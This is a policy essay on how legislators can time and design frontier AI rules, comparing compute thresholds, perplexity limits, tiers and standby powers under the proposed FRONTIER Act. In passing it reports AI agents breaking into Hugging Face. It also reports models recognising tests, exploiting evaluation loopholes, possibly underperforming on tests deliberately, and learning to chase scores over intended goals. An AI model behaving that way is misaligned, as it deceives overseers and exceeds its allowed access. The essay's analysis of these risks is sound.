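Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about 40 years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control often caught up despite the dilemma. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before making manufacturers cut emissions, but they understood how exhaust gases did harm and had familiar ways to limit them. The risks of civil aviation were harder to understand because serious accidents are rare and have complicated causes. Aviation became safe partly because a limited number of competent organisations run it, which made it possible to build precautions into equipment, training and procedures.

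Control has been slower where a technology caused harm in a way scientists had not known about, as when refrigerant gases damaged the ozone layer. It has also been difficult where the effects depend on how people use a technology, or where one name covers many different activities. Parson puts AI in this last group. That seems right for AI in general, but training the largest models is more like aviation, because only a few companies can afford it and they do it at a few sites. Early control is therefore more practical for these training runs than for AI as a whole, as long as they remain expensive.

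### Legislating ahead of the models

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) makes the best-known case for acting early. Its 24 contributors included academics and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all endorsed every claim. The paper defines frontier models as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon.

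Their argument depends on three features of these models. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, even after release, when users find new ways to prompt a model or connect it to other software. Safeguards against misuse can fail. And once a model exists, others can soon obtain or reproduce it. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted its parameters on several websites. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that outperformed it. A law passed after the harm can't recall copies already on thousands of computers, so duties have to apply during development.

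Anderljung and colleagues therefore want governments to help set safety standards, require developers to report what they are building, and create powers to enforce the standards, possibly through licences. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives examples of the duties this could involve, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and estimating how likely the main risks are. Anderljung and colleagues accept that waiting would provide better information about the risks, but conclude that uncertainty should not delay action, because regulation takes a long time to set up and AI is advancing quickly.

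Waiting can also make the eventual rule less effective. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares AI regulation with border closures in a pandemic. Closing borders works best before the virus has spread, when the evidence is weakest, and achieves much less by the time the government knows much more.

Critics object that the technology will have changed by the time early laws apply. Leicht's *A Moving Target* uses the EU's AI Act as its main example. The Act's drafters had to add rules for general-purpose models, including a threshold for training compute. Developers then began to get large improvements by letting models use more compute before answering, which the threshold does not measure. Leicht thinks SB 1047's thresholds would have had the same problem. GPT-5 supports this objection, since it was better than GPT-4.5 but probably took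 less compute to train.

The best reply is that many of the proposed duties do not depend on how developers build their models. Companies can report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and let outsiders test their systems whether the latest improvement came from more text or more reinforcement learning. The objection is therefore strong against detailed technical requirements but weak against early duties to provide information. Leicht supports such duties but considers them too modest for the problem. They are also hard to campaign for, because a legislator who hears that AI is the greatest danger in history will expect a solution of similar size.

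### Waiting for evidence and relying on existing law

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, thinks the greater danger is regulating too soon. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) asked Congress for a "learning period" free of new AI-specific rules. In testimony the following month, he described a choice between a technology "born free" and one born in a regulatory cage, and warned that European and state rules together would hold back American developers.

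Thierer credits a 1998 law with encouraging digital innovation by barring states from imposing new taxes on internet access or online sales for three years. According to R Street Institute's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be 'reckless'*, Thierer told a House subcommittee in September 2025 that Congress should do the same for AI. As the title indicates, the subcommittee also heard the opposite view. The precedent is not very close, because delaying a tax costs a state revenue, while delaying a safety rule may allow an accident that the rule would have prevented.

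Thierer's stronger argument is that many rules already exist. The R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review* quotes a 2024 statement by the Massachusetts attorney general's office that state laws on consumer protection, discrimination and data security apply to AI as they would in any other context. There is no regulatory lag where existing laws already cover a use of AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, also oppose most restrictions in advance, but they do not recommend simply waiting. They expect AI to change the economy slowly, because organisations take a long time to adopt new tools. They also think nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, since there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They therefore recommend that governments pursue what they call resilience, which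 means preferring policies that help whatever happens, such as transparency requirements, reports of AI failures, more research on how criminals actually use AI, and better defences for the systems criminals might attack.

They reject licences for developers and bans on open-weight models because these would restrict people's freedom on the basis of disputed beliefs and concentrate the market in a few companies. Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, adds that such restrictions would not delay the spread of dangerous abilities for long, because openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. An American agency would need more than a few months to write the rule.

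If legislators wait for evidence, it may come too late. If a serious incident in mid-2028 led to a law that took as long as California's, the law's duties would apply from June 2030. If training compute grew fivefold a year in the meantime, the largest training runs would by then be about 22 times as large as at the time of the incident. A three-year learning period followed by a law at the same speed would take almost five years, unless legislators prepared the law during that period.

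AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the premise that advanced AI will spread slowly, and predicts a sudden jump in ability within 2 to 10 years. Even if businesses adopt AI slowly, an attacker can use a model without first reorganising a company. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, so their case against restrictions depends on good defences rather than slow adoption.

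Existing law also leaves a gap. Consumer protection and discrimination laws mostly deal with harm that has already happened, and they give a developer little reason to tell a regulator that a new model did alarmingly well on a test of weapons knowledge.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that defences work against all attackers, whether or not they use AI, so building them doesn't require predicting what models will do. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and governments can help hospitals and schools find weaknesses in their software. But they admit that the American government has done little of this. Even on transparency, which people on both sides support, they had seen no concrete federal action by 2026. This is the weakest part of their position, because their strategy relies on preparing instead of restricting, and it fails without that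 preparation.

### Building capacity and acting on triggers

Another approach is to settle in advance what evidence would justify a rule. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, has promoted "if-then commitments" for this purpose. Under such a commitment, if a model has a specified dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must have specified protections in place before releasing it. Because the protections are required only once a model has the ability, companies do not pay for protection against abilities that never appear.

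California's June 2025 expert report focused on gathering evidence. It recommended transparency from developers, reporting of harmful incidents, independent testing and whistleblower protections. SB 53 put several of these ideas into law.

Kolt and colleagues write that a government needs the resources to act early and on a large scale, rules that can change with conditions, and risk thresholds that call for action to make such a system work. They point out that the AI Act allows changes to its list of high-risk uses without specifying what information would lead to one. They do not consider this a defect in itself, because no list of triggers could cover every possibility. Liu proposes a similar system for robots, in which regular reports on where companies use them would lead to intervention at agreed points.

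The legislature can complete the slow stages before anyone knows exactly which rule is needed. If it introduced a bill in January 2027 and moved at California's speed, an agency would have its powers, staff and reporting system by December 2028. After that, a new rule might take 4 to 12 months instead of 23, because the agency, like China's, would already have the powers it needed.

Leicht doubts that anyone can define good triggers. A vague trigger, such as an expert panel's judgement, leaves companies unsure when the law will apply to them, while a precise one, such as a score on a particular test, gives developers a reason to make a model do badly on it on purpose. Leicht also expects legislators to get little credit for a law that has no visible effect when it passes.

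An agency can reduce manipulation by using several kinds of evidence, including incident reports and the developer's own tests, so that its decision doesn't depend on a single score. The political objection is harder to answer. Legislators voted for the information duties in SB 53, but those duties applied within about three months of the governor's signature. That vote doesn't show that legislators would support restrictions that might not apply for years.

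Parson argues that rules made under great uncertainty must be easy to both loosen and tighten, and that technical bodies should have more authority to adjust them. Parson acknowledges that such delegation moves power away from elected legislators and makes it harder to hold decision-makers to account.

For a legislature starting in late 2026, building capacity is still the safest choice, because it depends least on an accurate forecast. It also has unusually wide support. Anderljung and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor, Leicht and the Californian experts all favour transparency and protection for whistleblowers. They disagree mainly about licences and other restrictions on building or releasing models. Legislators can start collecting information before they settle that dispute.

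### Critics of the race between law and technology

All of these positions assume that the law is behind, or soon will be, and has to catch up. Bennett Moses, as the opening section explained, rejects this as a general assumption. Ali, in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, applies a similar view to the AI industry. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the cloud computing market and can give preferred customers better access to chips. American legislators faced a similar problem when railways dominated the transport of coal, and they regulated the railways' prices. Governments could now require cloud companies to treat customers equally or, if necessary, separate their businesses. On this view, legislators should ask why they are not using the tools they have, instead of how early to begin making new ones.

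Sometimes a technology spreads because of a law. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an American law from 2000 that made electronic signatures valid, which helped people trust online transactions. They also credit the federal drone rules of 2016 with a rapid rise in registered drones and certified pilots, because companies then knew what they were allowed to do.

According to Genus and Stirling, some critics called Collingridge's dilemma "externalist", meaning that it treats technology as something that develops outside society and then affects it. Collingridge answered that the story of technology obviously includes its social and institutional side.

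The criticism does apply to the subtraction at the start of this section, which treats the forecast date as independent of the law, even though the law helps determine how much text developers can use. If courts enforced every website's terms of service, the supply of good text would fall by about half and would run out about ten months sooner at the past growth rate of training sets. If developers could use only public-domain and openly licensed text, the date would move about four and a half years earlier, from 2029 to 2024. A legislature that requires permission for training data therefore also brings forward the date by which its other rules need to be ready.

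These critics are right about market power and fraud, where the harm is familiar and remedies exist. They are less convincing about a model that unexpectedly learns to help people make weapons, because no existing rule clearly requires its developer to look for that ability or report it.

### Whether a data shortage gives lawmakers time

Some people who worry about rapid AI progress have hoped that a shortage of text would slow it down. They argue that no one can predict how long synthetic data and other substitutes will take to develop, so there is no reason to expect them to be ready just as the text runs out. If models then improve more slowly, investors will spend less on larger ones. Progress could slow for several years, which would give legislatures time to finish their rules.

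In November 2024, journalists reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all having trouble with their next models. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, doubted these reports in *Slower Scaling Gives Us Barely Enough Time To Invent Safe AI* (2024) because the companies had not disclosed how much data and compute they had used. It argued that even if progress did slow, machines far more capable than people would probably arrive in the mid-2030s instead of 2027 or 2028. That delay of about seven years would be slightly longer than the EU's 79 months. The group concluded that Congress should legislate immediately, since the extra time would help only if Congress had already started.

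Growth in training compute did slow. At fivefold growth a year, a model released two and a half years after GPT-4 would have used about 56 times GPT-4's compute, but most leading models of that period used less than three times GPT-4's compute. A shortage of varied text may have been one reason.

Growth in model size paused, as the argument predicted, but abilities kept improving because developers put more effort into reinforcement learning and let models reason for longer. Kolt and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, solved over 25 per cent of the problems on a difficult mathematics test, compared with 2 per cent for previous models. By METR's measure, the length of task that models can complete now doubles about twice as fast as it did between 2019 and 2025. The shortage of data may even have made legislators' work harder by pushing developers towards improvements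 that a compute threshold does not capture.

Progress might have been even faster without the shortage, which may have given legislators some extra time, though nobody can measure how much. But more time would not necessarily have produced a law. Congress has had 45 months since GPT-4's release, almost twice as long as California needed, and still has not passed a safety law for the largest models.

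A future slowdown would also be difficult to use for legislating, because outsiders might not notice the data shortage for a year or two. Larger models can make up for most of a shortage at first. A legislature that waited for clear signs of a slowdown would lose about as much time as an American agency needs to write a rule.

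## Writing rules that still fit when they apply

Training compute is a good first filter for deciding which developers a law should cover, but it works poorly alone. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, the threshold in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act. A law is more likely to still fit by the time it applies if developers can be covered in several ways and an agency can raise or lower the thresholds.

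### Compute thresholds and the supply of text

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The formula for compute-optimal training gives about 6 trillion tokens for a model at that threshold and about 18 trillion for one at the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Tenfold overtraining at the American threshold would raise the requirement to 58 trillion, well below the 102 trillion tokens of good text on the indexed web.

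These thresholds apply long before text runs out. GPT-4 passed the European threshold in 2023, and Grok 4 exceeded the American one about fivefold in 2025. A compute-optimal run on 300 trillion tokens, the central estimate of the stock, would use 270 times the compute set by the American threshold. At fivefold annual growth, covering that gap would take about three and a half years. The shortage of text matters to legislators mainly because it pushes developers towards improvements that compute doesn't measure.

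### How a threshold stops tracking ability

Better training methods weaken a threshold even if nothing else changes. Suppose the compute needed for a given performance falls 2.5-fold a year, the estimate Villalobos and colleagues cite. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP when a legislator introduces a bill would take only 1.7 × 10^25 after 23 months, the time California needed, and 10^25 after two and a half years.

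*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that nearly every major law or draft law on the most capable models relies on the assumption that ability comes mainly from pretraining with more compute and data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from letting models use more compute per answer, although larger pretraining runs still help.

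Post-training is easier to fit into a threshold, because a drafter can include its compute in the total. The limit of 10^26 operations in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The AI Act refers to the cumulative compute used for training, and Caputo thinks lawyers would have to stretch that phrase quite far to cover everything behind a reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that even a complete total has a weakness, because the same amount of compute produces different levels of ability depending on the training technique.

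Training compute doesn't include the compute a model uses when it answers. Caputo also objects to the word "model" in the AI Act, since much of the risk may come from systems and agents that developers build around a model.

Training compute already appears to be a poor guide to a model's ability, judging by Anthropic's own figures. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that some of the Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP had advanced the frontier, and that some took far less. IT之家 reported his statement in Chinese in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (“Anthropic says most Claude models this year took under 10²⁶ FLOP to train”). McCandlish credits much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He added that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the July 2026 Hugging Face incident outside the rules. In that incident, OpenAI agents broke into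 Hugging Face, a platform that developers use to share models.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that has trained one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer, but it has to report publicly only on its models above the threshold. It could therefore have to report on its largest model but not on a smaller, more capable one.

### Why legislators should still keep a threshold

Before training a model, a developer knows roughly how many operations it plans to use, but nobody can test the model's abilities until it exists. A compute threshold can therefore apply from the first day of training, as the FRONTIER Act's does. Small companies can also tell that they are exempt without hiring a lawyer or running a test.

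Caputo criticizes thresholds but sees two advantages in focusing on pretraining. Large runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so regulators can see who is preparing one. The burden also falls on a few rich companies instead of their users. Caputo worried that both advantages would disappear if pretraining stalled, because many more companies would catch up with the leaders. That has not happened yet at the top of the industry. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, estimates that only about five companies would fall into the Act's highest tier.

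The argument for thresholds is persuasive if crossing one leads to a closer look, and if a model below it can still come under the law. Article 51 of the AI Act follows this design. A model below the threshold still counts as a systemic risk if evaluations show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that it does. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" implies, because the EU's AI Office has limited staff and needs a way to choose which models to examine. But that is mainly a reason to give the office more staff.

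A compute threshold can be set low if the duties it triggers are light. Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish says the change may affect Anthropic more than most developers, since Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do. But a lower threshold would also cover smaller competitors, so the proposal isn't purely a sacrifice for Anthropic. Some models would still fall close to the new threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining works out at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so whether the model crossed 10^25 would depend on how much reinforcement learning followed.

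Caputo also considers a data trigger, which would require developers to report training on more than a set amount of data. Past training sets are evidence against this. A limit of 14 trillion tokens would have covered the smallest Llama 3 model, which was trained on 15 trillion, but not GPT-4, which was trained on an estimated 13 trillion with almost 30 times the compute. A trigger for sensitive material, such as large collections of biological data, is more promising because it targets a particular danger.

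### Comparing the ways to keep a rule current

Legislators can combine a threshold with several other policy tools. Where the record of past laws has no figure for speed, the table entry is a judgement.

| Device | What it measures | Who updates it | How fast | How developers could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Training compute | Legislature | Years | Train more efficiently, or use more compute per answer |
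| Threshold an agency can revise | Training compute | Agency | 12 to 30 months in the US | The same, until the agency acts |
| Tested ability | Results on tests for dangerous abilities | Agency and its testers | Months | Train a model to do badly on the test |
| Company size | Revenue or spending | Legislature or agency | Seldom urgent | Split the company or delay sales |
| Reporting and audits | What developers disclose and auditors find | Auditors, within agency rules | Continuously | Withhold information or choose a lenient auditor |
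| Sunset clause | Time since the law passed | Legislature | On a fixed date | Lobby against renewal |
| Standby powers | Evidence of an urgent danger | Minister or agency | Days | Conceal the evidence, or stay outside the law's definitions |

**Revisable thresholds.** The AI Act requires the Commission to update its coverage rules as technology advances. California's SB 53, as enacted, has the state's Department of Technology recommend changes to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can make them.

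The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the threshold by regulation, but not lower it. The official would have to review the number at least every two years and take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let smaller training runs produce the same abilities, but lowering it to 10^25 would take another act of Congress. An increase would take 18 to 30 months at the usual pace of American rulemaking, partly because it could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule.

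**Tested ability.** A test of whether a model can help someone attack a power grid measures the danger directly, however the developer produced the ability. A bad result is strong evidence of danger, so legislators can use tests to add models to a law's coverage. They should be cautious about using tests to exempt models, because a good result is only weak evidence of safety. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.

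**Company size.** Accountants already track a company's finances, which are easier to verify than its models' abilities. The federal discussion draft of June 2026 covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could have trained the largest models without having any duties under the draft.

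The FRONTIER Act mostly fixes this. Its lowest tier has no revenue test. The higher tiers count spending on AI development as well as revenue, over three years and across affiliated companies, so splitting a business would achieve little.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents, generally within 72 hours |
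| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework; pass it to an outside auditor every year; register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether safeguards are adequate |

A developer must meet both amounts to enter a higher tier, so part of the loophole remains. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion but sold nothing would have only the duties in the first row.

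According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill share requirements for safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection. California generally gives a developer 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York gives 72 hours. Information duties like these are the most durable part of the laws.

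The FRONTIER Act goes further by licensing private verifiers, who would report on the largest developers at least every six months. Applicants must explain how their methods will keep up with the technology, and the government must revoke a licence if those methods become obsolete. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this approach, says the approach avoids fixing a single testing method in statute.

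That is a real advantage, but a verifier would have only about five possible customers. Losing one would mean losing about a fifth of its possible business, which is a strong reason to be lenient. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest and an annual government study of the verifiers' independence. It also protects verifiers from most lawsuits. A plaintiff could recover damages for a death or injury caused by a model's failure only by proving the verifier's wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. The threat of losing the licence would therefore have to be the main deterrent to leniency.

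**Sunset clauses.** Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that under the June draft, the audit duties would have expired along with the three-year freeze on state laws unless Congress renewed them. The pairing was sensible because each side would have lost something it wanted if Congress did nothing. If only the audit duties had expired, their opponents could have won by blocking a vote.

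Three years may still be too long for a rule that stops others from acting. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, called three years "a lifetime in AI", according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). METR's time horizon would double five to ten times in that time, depending on which period is used to estimate the trend.

**Standby powers.** The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

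The order would take effect as soon as the government served it on the developer, so this is by far the fastest device in the table. But it applies only to a "frontier model", which the bill defines by the 10^26 threshold. If one of the smaller Claude models proved dangerous, the Secretary could not use this power against it. Fathom points out that the government also needs ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

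### Limits based on predicting text

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring progress by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the logarithm of perplexity, which is the same as the loss in the formula for data needs. This loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric average of the probabilities the models gave to the correct token rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

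Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, or roughly even odds on each token, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they have reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, as part of a wider proposal for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. They want perplexity used alongside other evaluations. They said OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety work, without knowing whether other companies were following similar standards, and that the pause had hurt it competitively.

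A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a compute threshold, which is that it accounts for better algorithms and better text. If either lets a developer train a stronger model with the same number of operations, the model's loss falls closer to the limit, but its training compute is no closer to the threshold.

A limit based on loss shares the other main weakness of a compute threshold, since it does not capture what happens after pretraining. Pachocki accepts this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made it the main point of his 4 December reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but argues that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

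Kaplan's figures compare loss with Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. They appear in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (“Anthropic responds to OpenAI's proposal for an AI speed limit”).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have restricted GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was much more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, likewise had nearly the same loss while their scores rose from 130 to 140. Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that OpenAI's curve shows little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress between them came from post-training. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so loss is a more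 informative measure now than it would have been in 2025.

Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed tasks can teach models to pursue high scores instead of the intended goal. In Anthropic's automated tests, larger models have recently shown less misaligned behaviour than smaller ones, which would count against that shift. But larger models are better at recognising tests, so the tests may understate their misalignment.

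Another obstacle is that different companies' scores are hard to compare. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, which no competitor can use, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief considers different laboratories' scores not directly comparable. Loss per token also depends on how the software splits text into tokens. Measuring loss per byte would remove that problem, but an independent body would still have to keep a secret set of test passages and run every developer's model on it.

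If good text runs out, pretraining could also stall just short of an agreed limit while reinforcement learning continued to make models more capable, so the limit would never apply. Kaplan's alternatives would handle that case better. They include tests of the finished model, direct tests of its ability to evade monitoring, outside auditors working inside the company, and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor. Perplexity is still worth reporting to a regulator, because it would give early warning of a sudden improvement in pretraining.

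### Testing a draft clause against three futures

Suppose a legislator introduces this clause in early 2027 and expects it to apply from January 2029:

> Before releasing a language model pretrained with more than 10^27 FLOP, a developer must test it for dangerous abilities and send the results to the agency.

The number looks forward-looking, at ten times the current American threshold. A compute-optimal model of that size needs about 58 trillion tokens.

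**Data limits pretraining.** If only the total quantity of text matters, training runs can grow to 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, and the clause covers the largest of them. Orion's difficulties suggest that developers may run out of varied text sooner. If they can find only 50 trillion sufficiently varied tokens, a compute-optimal run takes 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the clause covers no developer who trains compute-optimally.

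**Synthetic data is abundant.** Pretraining keeps growing, and a company two years behind the leader trains a model above the threshold just as the law takes effect. The clause then covers models that are no longer exceptional. It also misses smaller models trained on the output of stronger ones. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 100 trillion tokens generated by a leading model would take 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a seventeenth of the threshold, and the smaller model might acquire many of the leading model's abilities.

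**Progress comes mainly from reinforcement learning.** A developer uses 4 × 10^26 FLOP for pretraining and 1.6 × 10^27 for reinforcement learning. The total is twice the threshold, but the clause counts only the pretraining compute, which is a fifth of the total. The clause also doesn't apply if the developer keeps the model for its own research, because the developer never releases it.

Changing the number would not repair all of this. A redraft needs other ways to bring a developer under the law, and duties that don't depend on release:

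> 1. This law covers a developer if (a) any of its models took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, including reinforcement learning and fine-tuning; (b) the developer and its affiliates spent more than $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months; or (c) the agency finds, in a written decision, that one of its models has a dangerous ability listed in this law.
> 2. A covered developer must test its most capable models for the listed abilities before releasing them or using them widely within the company. It must repeat the tests after any change that substantially increases a model's ability, including more computing per answer. It must send the results to the agency and report serious incidents within 72 hours.
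> 3. The agency must review the amounts in paragraph 1 every year and may raise or lower them after public comment. In an emergency it may lower them immediately, for at most 180 days.
> 4. The power in paragraph 3 ends after five years unless the legislature renews it, but the duties in paragraph 2 do not end.

| Future | Main failure of the first draft | How the redraft responds |
|---|---|---|
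| Data limits pretraining | Few or no models reach 10^27 FLOP | The lower threshold and the spending test still cover the leaders |
| Synthetic data is abundant | Covers ordinary models, misses small ones trained by stronger ones | The agency can raise the threshold, or add a developer by written decision |
| Reinforcement learning dominates | Ignores most of the compute, and all internal use | Counts all training and applies before wide internal use |

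The redraft does not count the compute that other models used to generate training data, so a small company could train a dangerous model cheaply and stay below both thresholds. The law would then cover the model only if the agency decided that it should, and the agency would first have to learn that the model existed. The 10^25 threshold also covers some developers whose models are far from the frontier. The agency could keep their costs down by publishing and paying for a standard set of tests.

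The clause contains no date for when text runs out, so an error in the forecast would not require an amendment.

### What flexibility costs

The first draft was clearer than the redraft. Any engineer could tell whether a model had passed 10^27 FLOP, but lawyers will argue about which models are a company's "most capable" and when a change "substantially" increases ability. Training runs can last nine months and cost billions of dollars, so developers reasonably want to know the rules before they begin. The FRONTIER Act protects them by delaying any change to its thresholds for at least 180 days and applying the change only to later obligations. The redraft's emergency power expires because it gives up some of that protection for speed.

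The FRONTIER Act's central standard is vaguer still. Safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about the same model, because there is no common unit for comparing faster drug research with a small chance of a biological attack. Caputo thinks rules need to be specific to mean anything, but warns that too much detail causes problems when the technology changes. A workable division would let the agency change the numbers and the tests, while the legislature alone decides which harms count and what penalties apply.

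Flexible rules also give power to officials whom voters can't remove. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders come with safeguards that other standby powers could copy: written reasons, a quick hearing at which the government must justify the order, court review, and reports to Congress twice a year. Caputo also raises a concern about civil liberties, since a government able to monitor AI development closely could use that ability to monitor how people use AI.

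Lobbying is harder to guard against. A company that loses a vote on a fixed rule has to persuade the legislature to reopen it, but a rule under regular review gives the company another chance each time. The agency will also depend on the industry for much of its technical information. Developers are already closely involved in writing the federal rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes one developer's blueprint for turning the main state laws into federal law and then preempting the states. Anthropic gave Congress a draft bill that would have displaced significant parts of state law and made it very difficult for the government to block a model, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said he opposes broad preemption, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the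 Frontier Essay*.

Companies can have good reasons for such proposals, and Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed commercially sensitive information to make their cases about compute and perplexity. But an agency should not have to rely on what a company chooses to disclose during a dispute. It needs a legal right to every covered developer's training records, and it should publish the submissions it receives before changing a threshold. It also needs the power to raise or lower thresholds. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, companies could argue for a higher threshold at every review, but the agency could not adopt a lower one however strong the evidence.
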